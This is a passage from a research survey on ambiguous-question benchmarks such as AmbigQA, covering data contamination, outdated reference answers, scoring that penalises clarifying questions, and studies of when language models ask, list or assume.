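The routes can offset one another. Let *s* be the share of ambiguous questions in which an uncontaminated model notices the ambiguity. Let *a* be the share for which it has memorised a single answer, and *b* the share for which it has memorised every reading. If the model always follows its memory, and the memorised questions are otherwise no easier than the rest, its score changes by

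b × (1 − s) − a × s

If *s* is 60%, *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, the score falls by 8 percentage points even though the model has memorised something about 30% of the questions. If *b* is 30% instead, the two effects cancel out, and a researcher who looked only at the average would not see that half the test is contaminated.

The effect of memorisation also depends on what the benchmark scores. AmbigQA's F1 measure gives 67 for one correct date out of two and 0 for a wrong date, so memorising one date helps a model that would have got the date wrong and harms one that would have listed both. If the benchmark gives credit for clarifying questions, even memorising the rewrites may lower the score, because a model that has learned to list every answer is less likely to ask. About half of AmbigNQ's questions have only one answer, and a model is right to answer those at once. Researchers should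 therefore report results for ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately.

This argument is plausible but largely untested. The overlap studies show that models memorise single answers, but not how this affects their ability to detect ambiguity. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of an open model on NQ's answers and another on AmbigNQ's rewrites, then compare both with the original on new ambiguous questions. This would take fairly little compute, but fine-tuning on a concentrated set of questions differs from pretraining on trillions of words that include a few of them.

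### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions. Xu and colleagues built an index of 46 terabytes of text that can find any exact string within seconds. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and calculate

η = pieces found in the text / all pieces

They call a question "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between.

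The film question has 62 characters, so it yields only three pieces. If a web page has "film" instead of "movie", none of the three match and the question counts as clean. If the page starts the question with a small "w", two match, because the search is case-sensitive, and the question counts as suspicious. All three match if the page has only the rewrite "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out in cinemas?", which begins with the original wording, or if it gives the original question with a single date. Exact search would label the question dirty in both cases, although the two pages affect the model's score in opposite directions.

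Somebody therefore has to read the matching pages. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort theirs. In one large collection of filtered web text, 83% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format, and 11% appeared without an answer. In an unfiltered crawl from early 2025, the figures were 58% and 30%. For AmbigNQ, such a check would also have to record how many readings of the question each page gives.

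How much contamination a search finds depends on the text it covers. For SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, a search of one 2025 crawl found 2.7% of items contaminated, and a search of another found 33%. Companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders often search a public collection and have to guess how much of it a given model saw.

Other methods examine the model's behaviour. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and tested six models. When the new version referred to things indirectly, accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. A fall like this can mean that the models had memorised the original wording, or just that indirect questions are harder.

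Rewording an ambiguous question can also change its possible readings. "When did the first Harry Potter film reach cinemas?" is a natural paraphrase of the film question, but it excludes the premiere. A model that gave two dates for the original and one for the paraphrase would be right both times.

*Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) has a model choose between an original test item and reworded versions of it. A strong preference for the original suggests that the model has seen it before, provided that the researchers correct for any tendency to pick, say, option A. Researchers could help to separate the routes of contamination for AmbigNQ by offering a model the annotators' rewrites alongside new ones with the same meaning. If the model preferred the annotators' wording over hundreds of questions, such as "at the Odeon Leicester Square" over "at its London premiere", that would suggest it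 had seen the rewrites and not just NQ's questions.

Behavioural tests can give very different contamination rates from text searches. The MMLU study searched for text matching 513 questions and found 13.8% of them contaminated. When it tested whether models could reconstruct parts of the same questions, it flagged an average of 72.5%. Text search misses paraphrases, and a model may reconstruct part of a question because the wording is predictable, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many questions the models had memorised.

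Researchers can also compare a model's scores on the benchmark and on freshly written questions. *ConStat* (2024) tests for unexpectedly high benchmark performance and distinguishes between advantages tied to the exact wording, the particular questions or the benchmark as a whole. The estimates can be imprecise. For an instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the benchmark-wide advantage on a set of science questions was 5 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 0.1.

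A new version of AmbigNQ would also need new labels. AmbigNQ's annotators often disagreed about which answers to list, so a new team might find more readings per question than the original team did. A model could then score lower on the new version even if it had never seen the original data in training.

### What measurements on NQ show

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, had access to the training data of seven models: four Llama 1 models and three from the Pythia family. They searched it for sequences of at least eight tokens from NQ and 12 other benchmarks. They then estimated how much contamination had helped each model:

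estimated gain = score on all questions − score on questions without a substantial match

On NQ, the gain was statistically significant for only two of the seven models, the smallest Llama and the largest Pythia, and both results may well be flukes. Larger models generally benefited more from contamination in this study, so it would be strange for the Llama with 7 billion parameters to benefit when the 13, 33 and 65 billion versions did not. Singh and colleagues also chose the definition of a substantial match separately for each model to get the strongest result, and they acknowledge that this procedure can pick up noise.

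*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a later family, estimates that 52% of NQ was contaminated, with virtually no effect on performance. Half the questions can match without raising the score because a match doesn't mean that the training data also contained an answer. Singh and colleagues searched for only the question in NQ, and included the correct answer only for multiple-choice benchmarks. NQ's answers also come from Wikipedia, which nearly all language models are trained on, so a model can give the film's release date whether or not the question was in its training data.

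These results are reassuring about NQ as a test of factual knowledge, but they don't apply to ambiguity, because a single memorised date counts as correct on NQ and fails on AmbigNQ. No one seems to have published a measurement of how far AmbigNQ's labels or rewrites have entered training data, so it is unclear whether contamination makes current models look better or worse at noticing ambiguity, or by how much.

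### Answers that have gone out of date

For *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) asked annotators which questions in NQ-Open and three other datasets had answers that depend on when someone asks. Workers then wrote a short timeline for each time-dependent question from NQ-Open, giving the current answer, the previous one and the dates when each became or stopped being true. They used Wikipedia as it stood in February 2021, and a second worker checked the timelines for the development and test questions. Many of the answers had changed about once a year.

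NQ's annotators had often rejected questions that depend on the asker's location, because they couldn't agree on which place to assume. Zhang and Choi therefore took NQ-Open questions that named a place, removed the name and collected answers for several places.

Zhang and Choi estimate that roughly 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depend on time or place. Lee, Park and colleagues removed a similar share, 16%, of their AmbigNQ sample because the answers change. Min and colleagues had classed only 13% of their sample as time-dependent, which Zhang and Choi consider an underestimate. People often don't regard a time-dependent question as ambiguous, since it has only one answer if they assume it is about the present.

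*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) compared the 2018 and 2021 answers to 322 time-dependent questions from NQ-Open. The answers to 157 of them, just under half, had changed. If the same proportion held for all time-dependent questions, which make up 16.5% of NQ-Open, about 8% of the dataset was out of date by 2021. A version of T5 trained on the 2018 answers scored 36% against those answers and 17% against the 2021 answers.

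An up-to-date model has the opposite problem when the grader uses old answers. AmbigNQ's time-dependent readings stop at the end of 2017, so the reference answers to "When does the new family guy season come out?" are the start dates of seasons 14, 15 and 16, in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Four possible responses from a model today would score as follows:

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
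| The date of the newest season only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 2017 date only | 1 | 1/3 | 50 |
| All three reference dates | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| All three reference dates and the newest one | 3/4 | 1 | 86 |

Someone who asks this question today wants the first response, but it scores zero, while a list of seasons that ended years ago gets a perfect score.

Questions that weren't time-dependent at first can later gain new readings, which cause a similar error. Suppose AmbigNQ has one answer for who plays the lead in a film, and a studio has since released a remake. A model that names both actors has a precision of ½ and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 67. A model that lacks information about the remake and names only the original actor gets 100. If the benchmark scores only whether the model detects ambiguity, the better-informed model gets no credit, because the question is still labelled unambiguous.

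In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how often current answers conflict with old labels. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions in NQ and four other factual benchmarks, and an automated search to find the answers as of July 2025. In NQ, 24% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. They then tested eight models released in 2023 and 2024. Depending on the model, 9.5% to 24.1% of responses to NQ's time-sensitive questions matched the current answer but not the stored one, so the old labels marked these correct responses wrong.

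The upper end of that range, which comes from GPT-4o mini, is doubtful. It would mean that the model gave the new answer to practically every question whose stored answer had expired. A model released in July 2024 is unlikely to have given so many answers that were correct in July 2025. GPT-4o mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, which may partly explain why its own answers matched them so often.

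The automated search probably made other mistakes. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it classed 64% of the stored answers to time-sensitive questions as out of date. Random guesses at the current answers would have produced a figure of about 50%. In NQ, some mismatches may come from ambiguity. If a stored episode count includes bonus episodes and the search result doesn't, the answer looks outdated even though nothing has changed. When annotators checked 105 search results, they judged about 90% to reflect the evidence accurately.

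The 24% is also hard to reconcile with the 49% that Zhang and Choi found four years earlier. The studies chose their questions differently, and a set that includes facts which could change but rarely do will appear to age more slowly. If 16% of AmbigNQ's questions are time-dependent, the two rates imply that about 4% or 8% of all its reference answers are out of date. These outdated answers are few compared with the disagreements between annotators, and they wouldn't change an average score much. They matter far more when researchers report results by type of ambiguity, because nearly all of them belong to time-dependent questions.

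### What the remedies cost

A private test set prevents most accidental copying. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has private test labels. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites evidence that large training collections probably don't contain its test set, and Xu and colleagues found no contaminated WinoGrande items in their searches. NQ-Open lacks this protection because its test questions come from NQ's public development set.

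Keeping a test set private makes it harder for outside researchers to correct disputable labels. Lee, Park and colleagues could correct AmbigNQ's labels only because those labels were public. A private set also doesn't stay entirely private when researchers use it to test a model that runs on a company's servers, because they have to send the questions to that company.

Regularly refreshed questions deal with both contamination and ageing. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) lists several such benchmarks, including FreshQA, with 600 questions, and RealTimeQA, with about 5,000. AmbigNQ is larger than either, and relabelling it as it was first labelled would take up to three people for each development or test question. Each new edition would also differ in difficulty, so scores from different years wouldn't be directly comparable. New questions also tend to be about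 the news. Zhang and Choi give the example of how much Elon Musk's deal for Twitter was worth, which is a recent fact but doesn't keep changing.

Researchers could reduce the work by rechecking only the questions whose answers are likely to have changed. Piryani and colleagues sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from those whose answers change within an hour to those whose answers never change. They also marked 1,121 whose rate of change depends on circumstances, such as who leads the Olympic medal table, which changes constantly during the Games but not between them. Language models assigned the classes, and human annotators agreed with 76% of those they checked, so a rechecking schedule based on these classes would miss some changes.

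Removing time-dependent questions altogether takes less work. A small classifier that Zhang and Choi trained in 2021 identified them with 94% accuracy, about the same as people. But real users ask such questions, and how an assistant handles them matters. Removing them also leaves in questions that gain a new meaning because of a remake or a namesake.

Benchmark makers can also keep the old answers and add a date to each question. With "as of September 2017" added, the *Family Guy* question has one correct answer, and it stays correct. In 2021, adding dates made models less accurate even on questions whose answers don't change. A system that searches Wikipedia fell from 44% to 29%, and one that answers from memory fell from 27% to 20%. Further training recovered most of the loss, and newer models may not have the problem.

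Adding a date to a question also removes the ambiguity that AmbigNQ was meant to test. This is a loss only for assistants that don't receive today's date with every conversation. For those that do, a user who asks about "the new season" is not being ambiguous, and an undated test question leaves out information the assistant would normally have. Researchers could check whether a model uses the date correctly by including each question both with and without it, since neither version is enough alone. The model should list several seasons for the undated version and give one for the dated version.

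## What is lost when the model cannot ask back

Someone who hears an undated question about "the new season" can ask which season the speaker means, but a model that does the same on AmbigQA scores zero. Min and colleagues left out clarifying questions to avoid "prolonging the user's information-seeking session". Earlier research on clarifying questions had often used searches such as the single word "dinosaur", which doesn't reveal what the person wants to know. The questions in Natural Questions make that clear, so a list of answers can often satisfy the person who asked, and leaving out clarifying questions was a reasonable choice for a search task in 2020.

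### How AmbigQA scores a response

A model's response to an AmbigQA question is a list of *m* pairs, each made up of a rewritten question *x* and an answer *y*. The reference list has *n* such pairs. A pair gets a correctness score *c* of 0 if its answer matches no reference answer. If the answer does match, *c* is the similarity between the model's rewrite and the annotators' rewrite, from 0 to 1. These scores take the place of simple matches in the precision and recall behind F1:

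precision = (sum of *c*) / *m*

recall = (sum of *c*) / *n*

Min and colleagues report three versions of the score, each with a different measure of similarity. The simplest ignores the rewrites and sets the similarity to 1 for every matching answer. Another uses BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. The strictest, EDIT-F1, compares only the words that each rewrite adds to or removes from the original question. If the reference changes "Who made the play the crucible?" to "Who wrote the play the crucible?" and the model instead adds "in 2012" to the original, the similarity is 0, although the two rewrites are nearly the same.

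For the Harry Potter film, the annotators added "at the Odeon Leicester Square" to one rewrite and "in cinemas" to the other. Some possible responses would score as follows:

| Response | F1, answers only | F1 with EDIT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both dates, with "at its London premiere" and "in cinemas" | 100 | 61 |
| 16 November only, with "in cinemas" | 67 | 67 |
| A wrong date | 0 | 0 |
| "Do you mean the premiere or the cinema release?" | 0 | 0 |

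The clarifying question includes both readings, which is the hard part of the task, but it scores the same as a wrong answer because it contains no date. A model that guesses the cinema release gets 67. Under EDIT-F1 that guess even beats the model that found both dates, whose phrase "at its London premiere" shares only the word "at" with the annotators' wording. Training a model to maximise this score would teach it never to ask for clarification.

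### Asking for a judgement and watching the response

Researchers have still used AmbigQA's questions to study clarification. They can ask a model whether a question is ambiguous and compare its yes or no with the annotators' label. This is easy to score, but users don't prompt a model to look for ambiguity. Or they can give the model only the question and have another model, called a judge, label the response as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. This is closer to ordinary use, but the result depends on the judge.

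Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing*, from May 2026, did both with a random sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions. The annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous, and had written 2,460 rewrites for the ambiguous ones. Ten models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano labelled the answers. Each model did both tasks with and without Wikipedia passages; the table gives the results without them. The fourth column averages the second and third, and the last two show how often the model asked a clarifying question when it was supposed to answer.

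| Model | Ambiguous questions judged correctly | Unambiguous questions judged correctly | Average | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
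| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 59.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 53.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 50.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but none asked a clarifying question about more than 5% of them. Seven models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet answered about 92%, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 86%. Refusals were very rare. Most models asked even less often when they also received Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. They suggest this is because training rewards models for answering, but they didn't test that explanation.

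### Whether the models "know"

The second column of the table greatly overstates how well the models detect ambiguity. A model that ignored the question and said "ambiguous" 70% of the time would correctly label about 70% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the unambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored nearly the same, with 69.7% and 31.8%. Averaging the two columns corrects for this, because a model that guesses at random averages 50% however often it says "ambiguous". The best model averages 62%, and three of the ten are within the margin of error of 50%.

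The phrase "knowing but not showing" overstates how well the models detect ambiguity. Su and Cardie acknowledge that many models over-predict it. GPT-4.1 also labelled more than half of the rewrites ambiguous, although annotators had written them to have one meaning. When models correctly labelled a question ambiguous, they often gave a different reason from the annotators. They over-reported names shared by several people or things and under-reported questions of scope, such as whether the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" should be a continent or a battle.

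Some of these apparent mistakes may come from the labels. AmbigNQ's workers often missed readings that other workers found, so a model that calls an "unambiguous" question ambiguous may have found a reading they overlooked. The prompt also defined ambiguity broadly, to include any question without enough context to determine its meaning. More elaborate methods don't do much better, though. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had a model propose clarified versions of a question, grouped those that meant the same thing and measured how widely the remaining readings were spread. The method's average AUC across AmbigQA, AMBROSIA and a set of questions about images was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

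The low asking rates are more reliable, because an explicit question is easy to recognise. Still, GPT-5 nano was an unreliable judge. It was supposed to mark a response as "only answered" if it contained an answer and neither a refusal nor a clarifying question. By its own labels, at least 99% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions met that definition, but it marked only 92% as "only answered". Its labels were inconsistent for more responses than it marked as containing a clarifying question.

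Su and Cardie also discouraged questions by asking the models to answer directly, with no user there to reply. And their labels don't distinguish guessing one answer without mentioning the ambiguity from listing every answer. A response that gave both dates for the Harry Potter film would count as "only answered", even though it shows the reader that the question is ambiguous.

### Results from 2026 models

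The models in that experiment date from 2023 to 2025. (The Claude models are 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku in the paper's text, but one of its tables lists identifiers for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.) Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, this time with a simulated user who could reply. They ran each question once for every reading, for a total of 3,649 conversations. Without any hint that the questions were ambiguous, both models usually tried to answer in the first turn, and they made an average of 0.88 (Claude) and 0.81 (GPT) wrong assumptions per conversation.

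The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. In one prompt, they told it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. In another, they gave more selective advice, which they had developed by reviewing earlier conversations for mistakes.

| GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA | No guidance | Selective advice | Told to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 63.5% | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| Average length in turns | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
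| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.83 |
| Conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question | 31.8% | 39.5% | 24.6% |

Telling the model to ask questions cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds. But conversations became more than twice as long, the model kept returning to matters the user had already settled, and fewer of its final answers were correct. So asking more often isn't necessarily better. Even when the model was advised to ask selectively, about three conversations in five contained a wrong assumption or a needless question.

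The bottom row also reflects how Dutta and colleagues weighted the readings. A model that always answers immediately with one reading can be right in only one of the conversations built from each question, so its best possible score is 1,142 out of 3,649, or 31.3%. GPT-5.4 scored almost exactly that without guidance. If 90% of people who asked about the Harry Potter film wanted the cinema release, an immediate answer about that release would suit them, but it would succeed in only one conversation out of two in this test.

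The researchers also gave no credit for lists of answers. They wanted to study conversation, so they treated each answer in a list as a separate assumption. AmbigQA gives credit only for lists, so neither test can show whether a model chooses sensibly between asking a clarifying question and listing answers.

### When to answer, list or ask

A simple calculation shows when each choice is best. Suppose that giving the user what they wanted is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that the likeliest reading is the right one, *c* the cost to the user of a clarifying question, and *d* the cost of reading through answers to all the readings. The expected values are then:

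- answering the likeliest reading: *p*
- asking: 1 − *c*
- listing every reading: 1 − *d*

Asking is the best choice only if *c* is smaller than both *d* and the risk of a wrong guess, 1 − *p*. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the choice depends on the request and the setting.

| Request | *p* | *c* | *d* | Answer | Ask | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film date, on a screen | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | **0.95** |
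| Film date, read aloud | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Wedding speech | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.30 | **0.80** | 0.10 |

On a screen, the assistant can give both film dates in one sentence, so listing them is the best choice. A spoken list takes longer to hear, so a direct answer is slightly better there. For the wedding speech, *p* is the chance that the user would be happy with a speech that mentions no names or stories. No short list could cover every possible couple, so the assistant should ask.

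Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, use a similar calculation to train an assistant. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer, minus a penalty α for each clarifying question and a penalty β for each word of the answer. A question that would raise expected accuracy by δ is worth asking when α is less than δ, and a list that adds *m* words for the same gain is worth giving when β × *m* is less than δ. The assistant receives both penalties as part of its input, so one model can learn to list on a desktop and ask in a car. The trained models adapted to the penalties, but models that were only prompted with them did not, even when they reasoned step by step.

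These calculations assume that the model knows the answer once the meaning is clear. GPT-4.1 answered only 55% of the rewrites correctly in the experiment by Su and Cardie, and for just 21% of the ambiguous questions did it get every rewrite right. Let *k* be the probability that it knows the answer to whichever reading the user meant. Answering at once is then worth *p* × *k* and asking is worth *k* − *c*, so asking beats answering only if

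*k* × (1 − *p*) > *c*

With *c* at 0.2, a model that knows everything should ask rather than guess when *p* is below 0.8. A model with *k* at 0.55 should ask only when *p* is below about 0.64, because it often won't know the answer even after the user replies. Listing answers also works less well for this model, since a longer list gives it more chances to include a wrong date.

Zhang and Choi built this idea into their test of when to ask. They allowed a model to clarify only a fixed share of questions, so it had to pick those where a reply would help most. On AmbigQA, their best methods for GPT-3 obtained 17% of the possible improvement by clarifying 10% of the questions, and 49% by clarifying 30%. Choosing at random would have obtained 10% and 30%. GPT-3 is an old model, but the test has the advantage of penalising useless clarifying questions without requiring researchers to decide how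 much each one should count against the model.

### How likely each reading is

AmbigQA doesn't provide *p*, the hardest number to obtain. Min and colleagues asked for "equally plausible" answers, but the readings of real questions are rarely equally likely. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which usually refers to American money and only occasionally to Canadian or Australian. Berant and colleagues found some implausible readings in AmbigQA and kept only the questions where Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the annotators about whether the question was ambiguous.

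Zhang and Choi used the original answers in Natural Questions to estimate how likely each reading of a question was, assuming that annotators read the questions as searchers would. With readings weighted by these estimates, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%. With all readings weighted equally, it raised accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. Equal weighting therefore increased the apparent benefit of asking from 10 points to 18 for the same model and dataset. The original answers are only a rough guide to what searchers wanted, because the annotators looked at just one Wikipedia page, but equal weights are probably worse.

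Benchmarks that let the model ask tend to make guessing look riskier than it is. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole conversation as success minus the length of the assistant's messages and penalties for unhelpful questions, which treats clarification much more fairly than AmbigQA does. But it removes questions with one dominant reading, then makes the remaining readings equally likely. This is a good test of whether a model can ask well, but it can't show whether the model can tell when not to ask, because the questions that call for that are gone.

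### When a low asking rate is a fault

By the calculation above, a model that rarely asks about AmbigQA's questions may be behaving sensibly. About three-quarters of the ambiguous questions in the development set have only two or three answers, so a model can usually list them in a sentence or two. Many others have a reading that most people would intend. The models in Su and Cardie's experiment were at fault when they gave one answer to a question with several likely readings without mentioning the others, but the asking rate doesn't show how often that happened.

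Which items a model asks about matters as much as how often it asks. Claude Haiku had the highest asking rate on ambiguous questions, but its rate was slightly higher on unambiguous ones. That works out to about 28 questions on the 575 ambiguous items and 23 on the 425 unambiguous ones. Claude Sonnet asked about 13 times on the ambiguous items and only once on the others. A ranking by asking rate would put Haiku first, even though Sonnet was much better at asking only when the question was ambiguous.

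A low rate is a fault when the missing fact is one that only the user knows, no short list covers the possibilities, and a wrong guess would be expensive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of how people make this choice, proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with what they could do if they knew everything relevant. The simple calculation leaves out such losses because it values every wrong answer at 0. Suppose instead that a wrong answer does harm *h*. Answering is then worth

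*p* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

A wrong guess about the electric car's range could leave the family stranded on the drive to Nice. If *h* is 5 and the assistant is 90% sure of the range, answering is worth only 0.4, while asking is still worth 0.8. Asking is therefore better here, even though 90% was sure enough to answer the question about the date of a film.

The opposite happens when mistakes are easy to correct. A user who receives a speech without names will notice at once and can supply them. If having to correct a bad first draft lowers the value of the result by *r*, writing the draft immediately is worth 1 − (1 − *p*) × *r*. With *p* at 0.3, drafting beats asking only if *r* is below about 0.29. Some users will happily skim a draft and reply with the names, while others will be annoyed at having to read a page of platitudes. But this argument depends on the user noticing the mistake. Someone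 who is given a film's premiere date without being told that's what it is has no reason to suspect that it isn't the date they wanted.

### Credit for a stated assumption

An assistant can avoid that problem without asking, by stating which reading it has answered. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, October 2026) includes this option in its scoring. The paper studies questions about Indian mutual funds, such as "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" Investors can buy the fund directly or through a distributor, who takes a commission. Over the same three years, the direct version returned 14.72% a year and the distributor version 13.97%. Both figures are correct, but only one applies to any given holding.

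The researchers set out what an assistant should do, in order of preference:

1. Use what it already knows about the investor.
2. Otherwise, state the basis of the answer and name the alternatives that matter, which here means giving both returns with labels.
3. Ask only if it has no basis for an answer.
4. Decline if the data can't answer the question.

An alternative matters if it would change the answer by more than a set tolerance. For returns, the tolerance is 5% of the correct figure or half a percentage point, whichever is larger. The HDFC fund only just qualifies, with a gap of 0.75 points against a tolerance of 0.74. This rule prevents a model from earning credit for distinctions that make no practical difference.

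Eleven current models answered questions about real funds. Some questions left out the version of the fund, and others left out whether the investor had invested a lump sum or paid in monthly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol extracted what each answer said, and the researchers counted only the 713 answers on which the two agreed. Of these, 149 (21%) silently picked one reading, and five models produced 140 of them. In the counted answers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always mentioned what the question had left open, but this result needs some caution because they also did the extracting. If every disagreement between them counted as a silent choice, their rates for answers based on data they had looked up themselves could be as high as 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

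So the strongest models' answers often do indicate an ambiguity, at least when the input includes the alternatives. A test that counted only clarifying questions would miss this. But listing the alternatives has a weakness too. In 130 of the 145 answers that gave both returns, the model started with whichever version was in the first column of the data, and a hurried reader might read only that figure.

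Models did far worse when they received one figure with a vague label. In one test, the user asked how much money had flowed into a category of funds, but the data contained only the change in the funds' total value, labeled "growth". GPT-4.1 reported this change as the inflow, which overstated the true amount by a factor of 2.9. GPT-4.1 and two other models were wrong in 96 of 126 such answers. In the wider test, these three models asked the user a question in only one of 162 answers, compared with 43 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking so rarely was a fault here, because the models had no alternatives to list and mostly gave no warning.

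The researchers also tried a prompt that made a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, check whether its data matched the question. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but the number of questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even when the data was complete and clearly labelled, the model asked in 21 of 53 cases. The researchers calculated that the model might as well always ask if a needless question is less than half as bad for the user as a wrong answer, but is better off without the check if a needless question is about as bad or worse.

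A benchmark that gives credit for stating assumptions also needs a judge that notices when an answer leaves its assumption unstated. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge answers to the vague questions. They gave it the data and a description of what each figure measured, but not the meaning the user had intended. It passed 42 of the 52 answers that relied on one reading without saying so. This is understandable, since such an answer does address the question as worded. The researchers suggest that judges may need to be told to require a stated reading, or be given a reference answer for each reading, but they tested neither.

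AmbigNQ's annotators wrote a separate question for each answer, and a scorer could use these questions as references. It could give full credit to "It reached cinemas on 16 November 2001", because that answer specifies which release the date refers to, and less to "16 November 2001". It could also credit a clarifying question that separates the annotated readings, with a deduction for the extra turn.

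## Simulated users who answer the model's questions

In interactive benchmarks, researchers evaluate a model's clarifying question by answering it and checking whether the model then completes the task, rather than by grading the question's wording. They start with a complete request that has a known solution and show the tested model only a shortened version. They give the complete version to a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user and supplies missing details when the tested model asks for them.

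### One conversation, from request to test

In an example from *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the user asks for a function that ranks historical artifacts in a database to show which ones "need urgent care", but doesn't explain what makes an artifact urgent.

The tested model reads the structure of the database and asks which score determines urgency. The simulator replies that it is the Artifact Vulnerability Score, or AVS. The model looks for AVS in the knowledge base that comes with the database but finds no definition, because the researchers removed it. So the model asks for the formula, and the simulator replies that AVS is IF multiplied by CPI. The knowledge base still defines those two quantities, which lets the model work out the whole calculation:

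AVS = historical rating × cultural score × (10 − conservation status) / 30

An artifact with a historical rating of 8, a cultural score of 9 and a conservation status of 7 would score 7.2. A model that guessed and ranked the artifacts by conservation status alone would produce a different list and fail.

The model's first attempt at the SQL contains a syntax error. It receives the error message and corrects the code, and an automatic test confirms that the ranking is right. The simulator then makes a follow-up request for the latest risk level and conservation priority of the most urgent artifact. The model completes the task only if it also answers the follow-up correctly.

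### Three interactive benchmarks

Vijayvargiya and colleagues built Ambig-SWE on the same plan for software tasks. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, which applies the plan to agents that search the web.

| | Ambig-SWE | DiscoBench | BIRD-Interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a reported fault in a program | Answer a question that takes several linked web searches | Query or change a database |
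| Size | 500 reports | 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities | 600 tasks in the full set, each with a follow-up request |
| What the simulator has | The complete report and the names of the files to change | A prepared clue for each ambiguity | The correct SQL, with the part that settles each ambiguity marked |
| What counts as success | The program passes its tests | The final answer matches the reference | The SQL passes its tests |

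For Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared three conditions: the complete report, the shortened report with no chance to ask, and the shortened report with compulsory questions. All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked than when they couldn't, with a relative gain of up to 74%. (The relative figures are safer than the absolute ones. The paper puts Qwen 3 Coder's success rate with questions at 46% in one place, while other figures in it imply about 55%.)

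What the models asked affected how much useful information they got. Llama 3.1 70B asked whether there were any known workarounds for one fault, and the simulator had no information. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the faulty code was and got the name of the file. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions, only about things they couldn't find out themselves. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

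In a separate experiment, models were randomly given either the complete or the shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. With the prompt that most strongly encouraged questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 82% of the shortened reports and 3% of the complete ones. Llama 3.1 70B did so for 94% and 93%, so whether it asked had almost nothing to do with whether information was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions.

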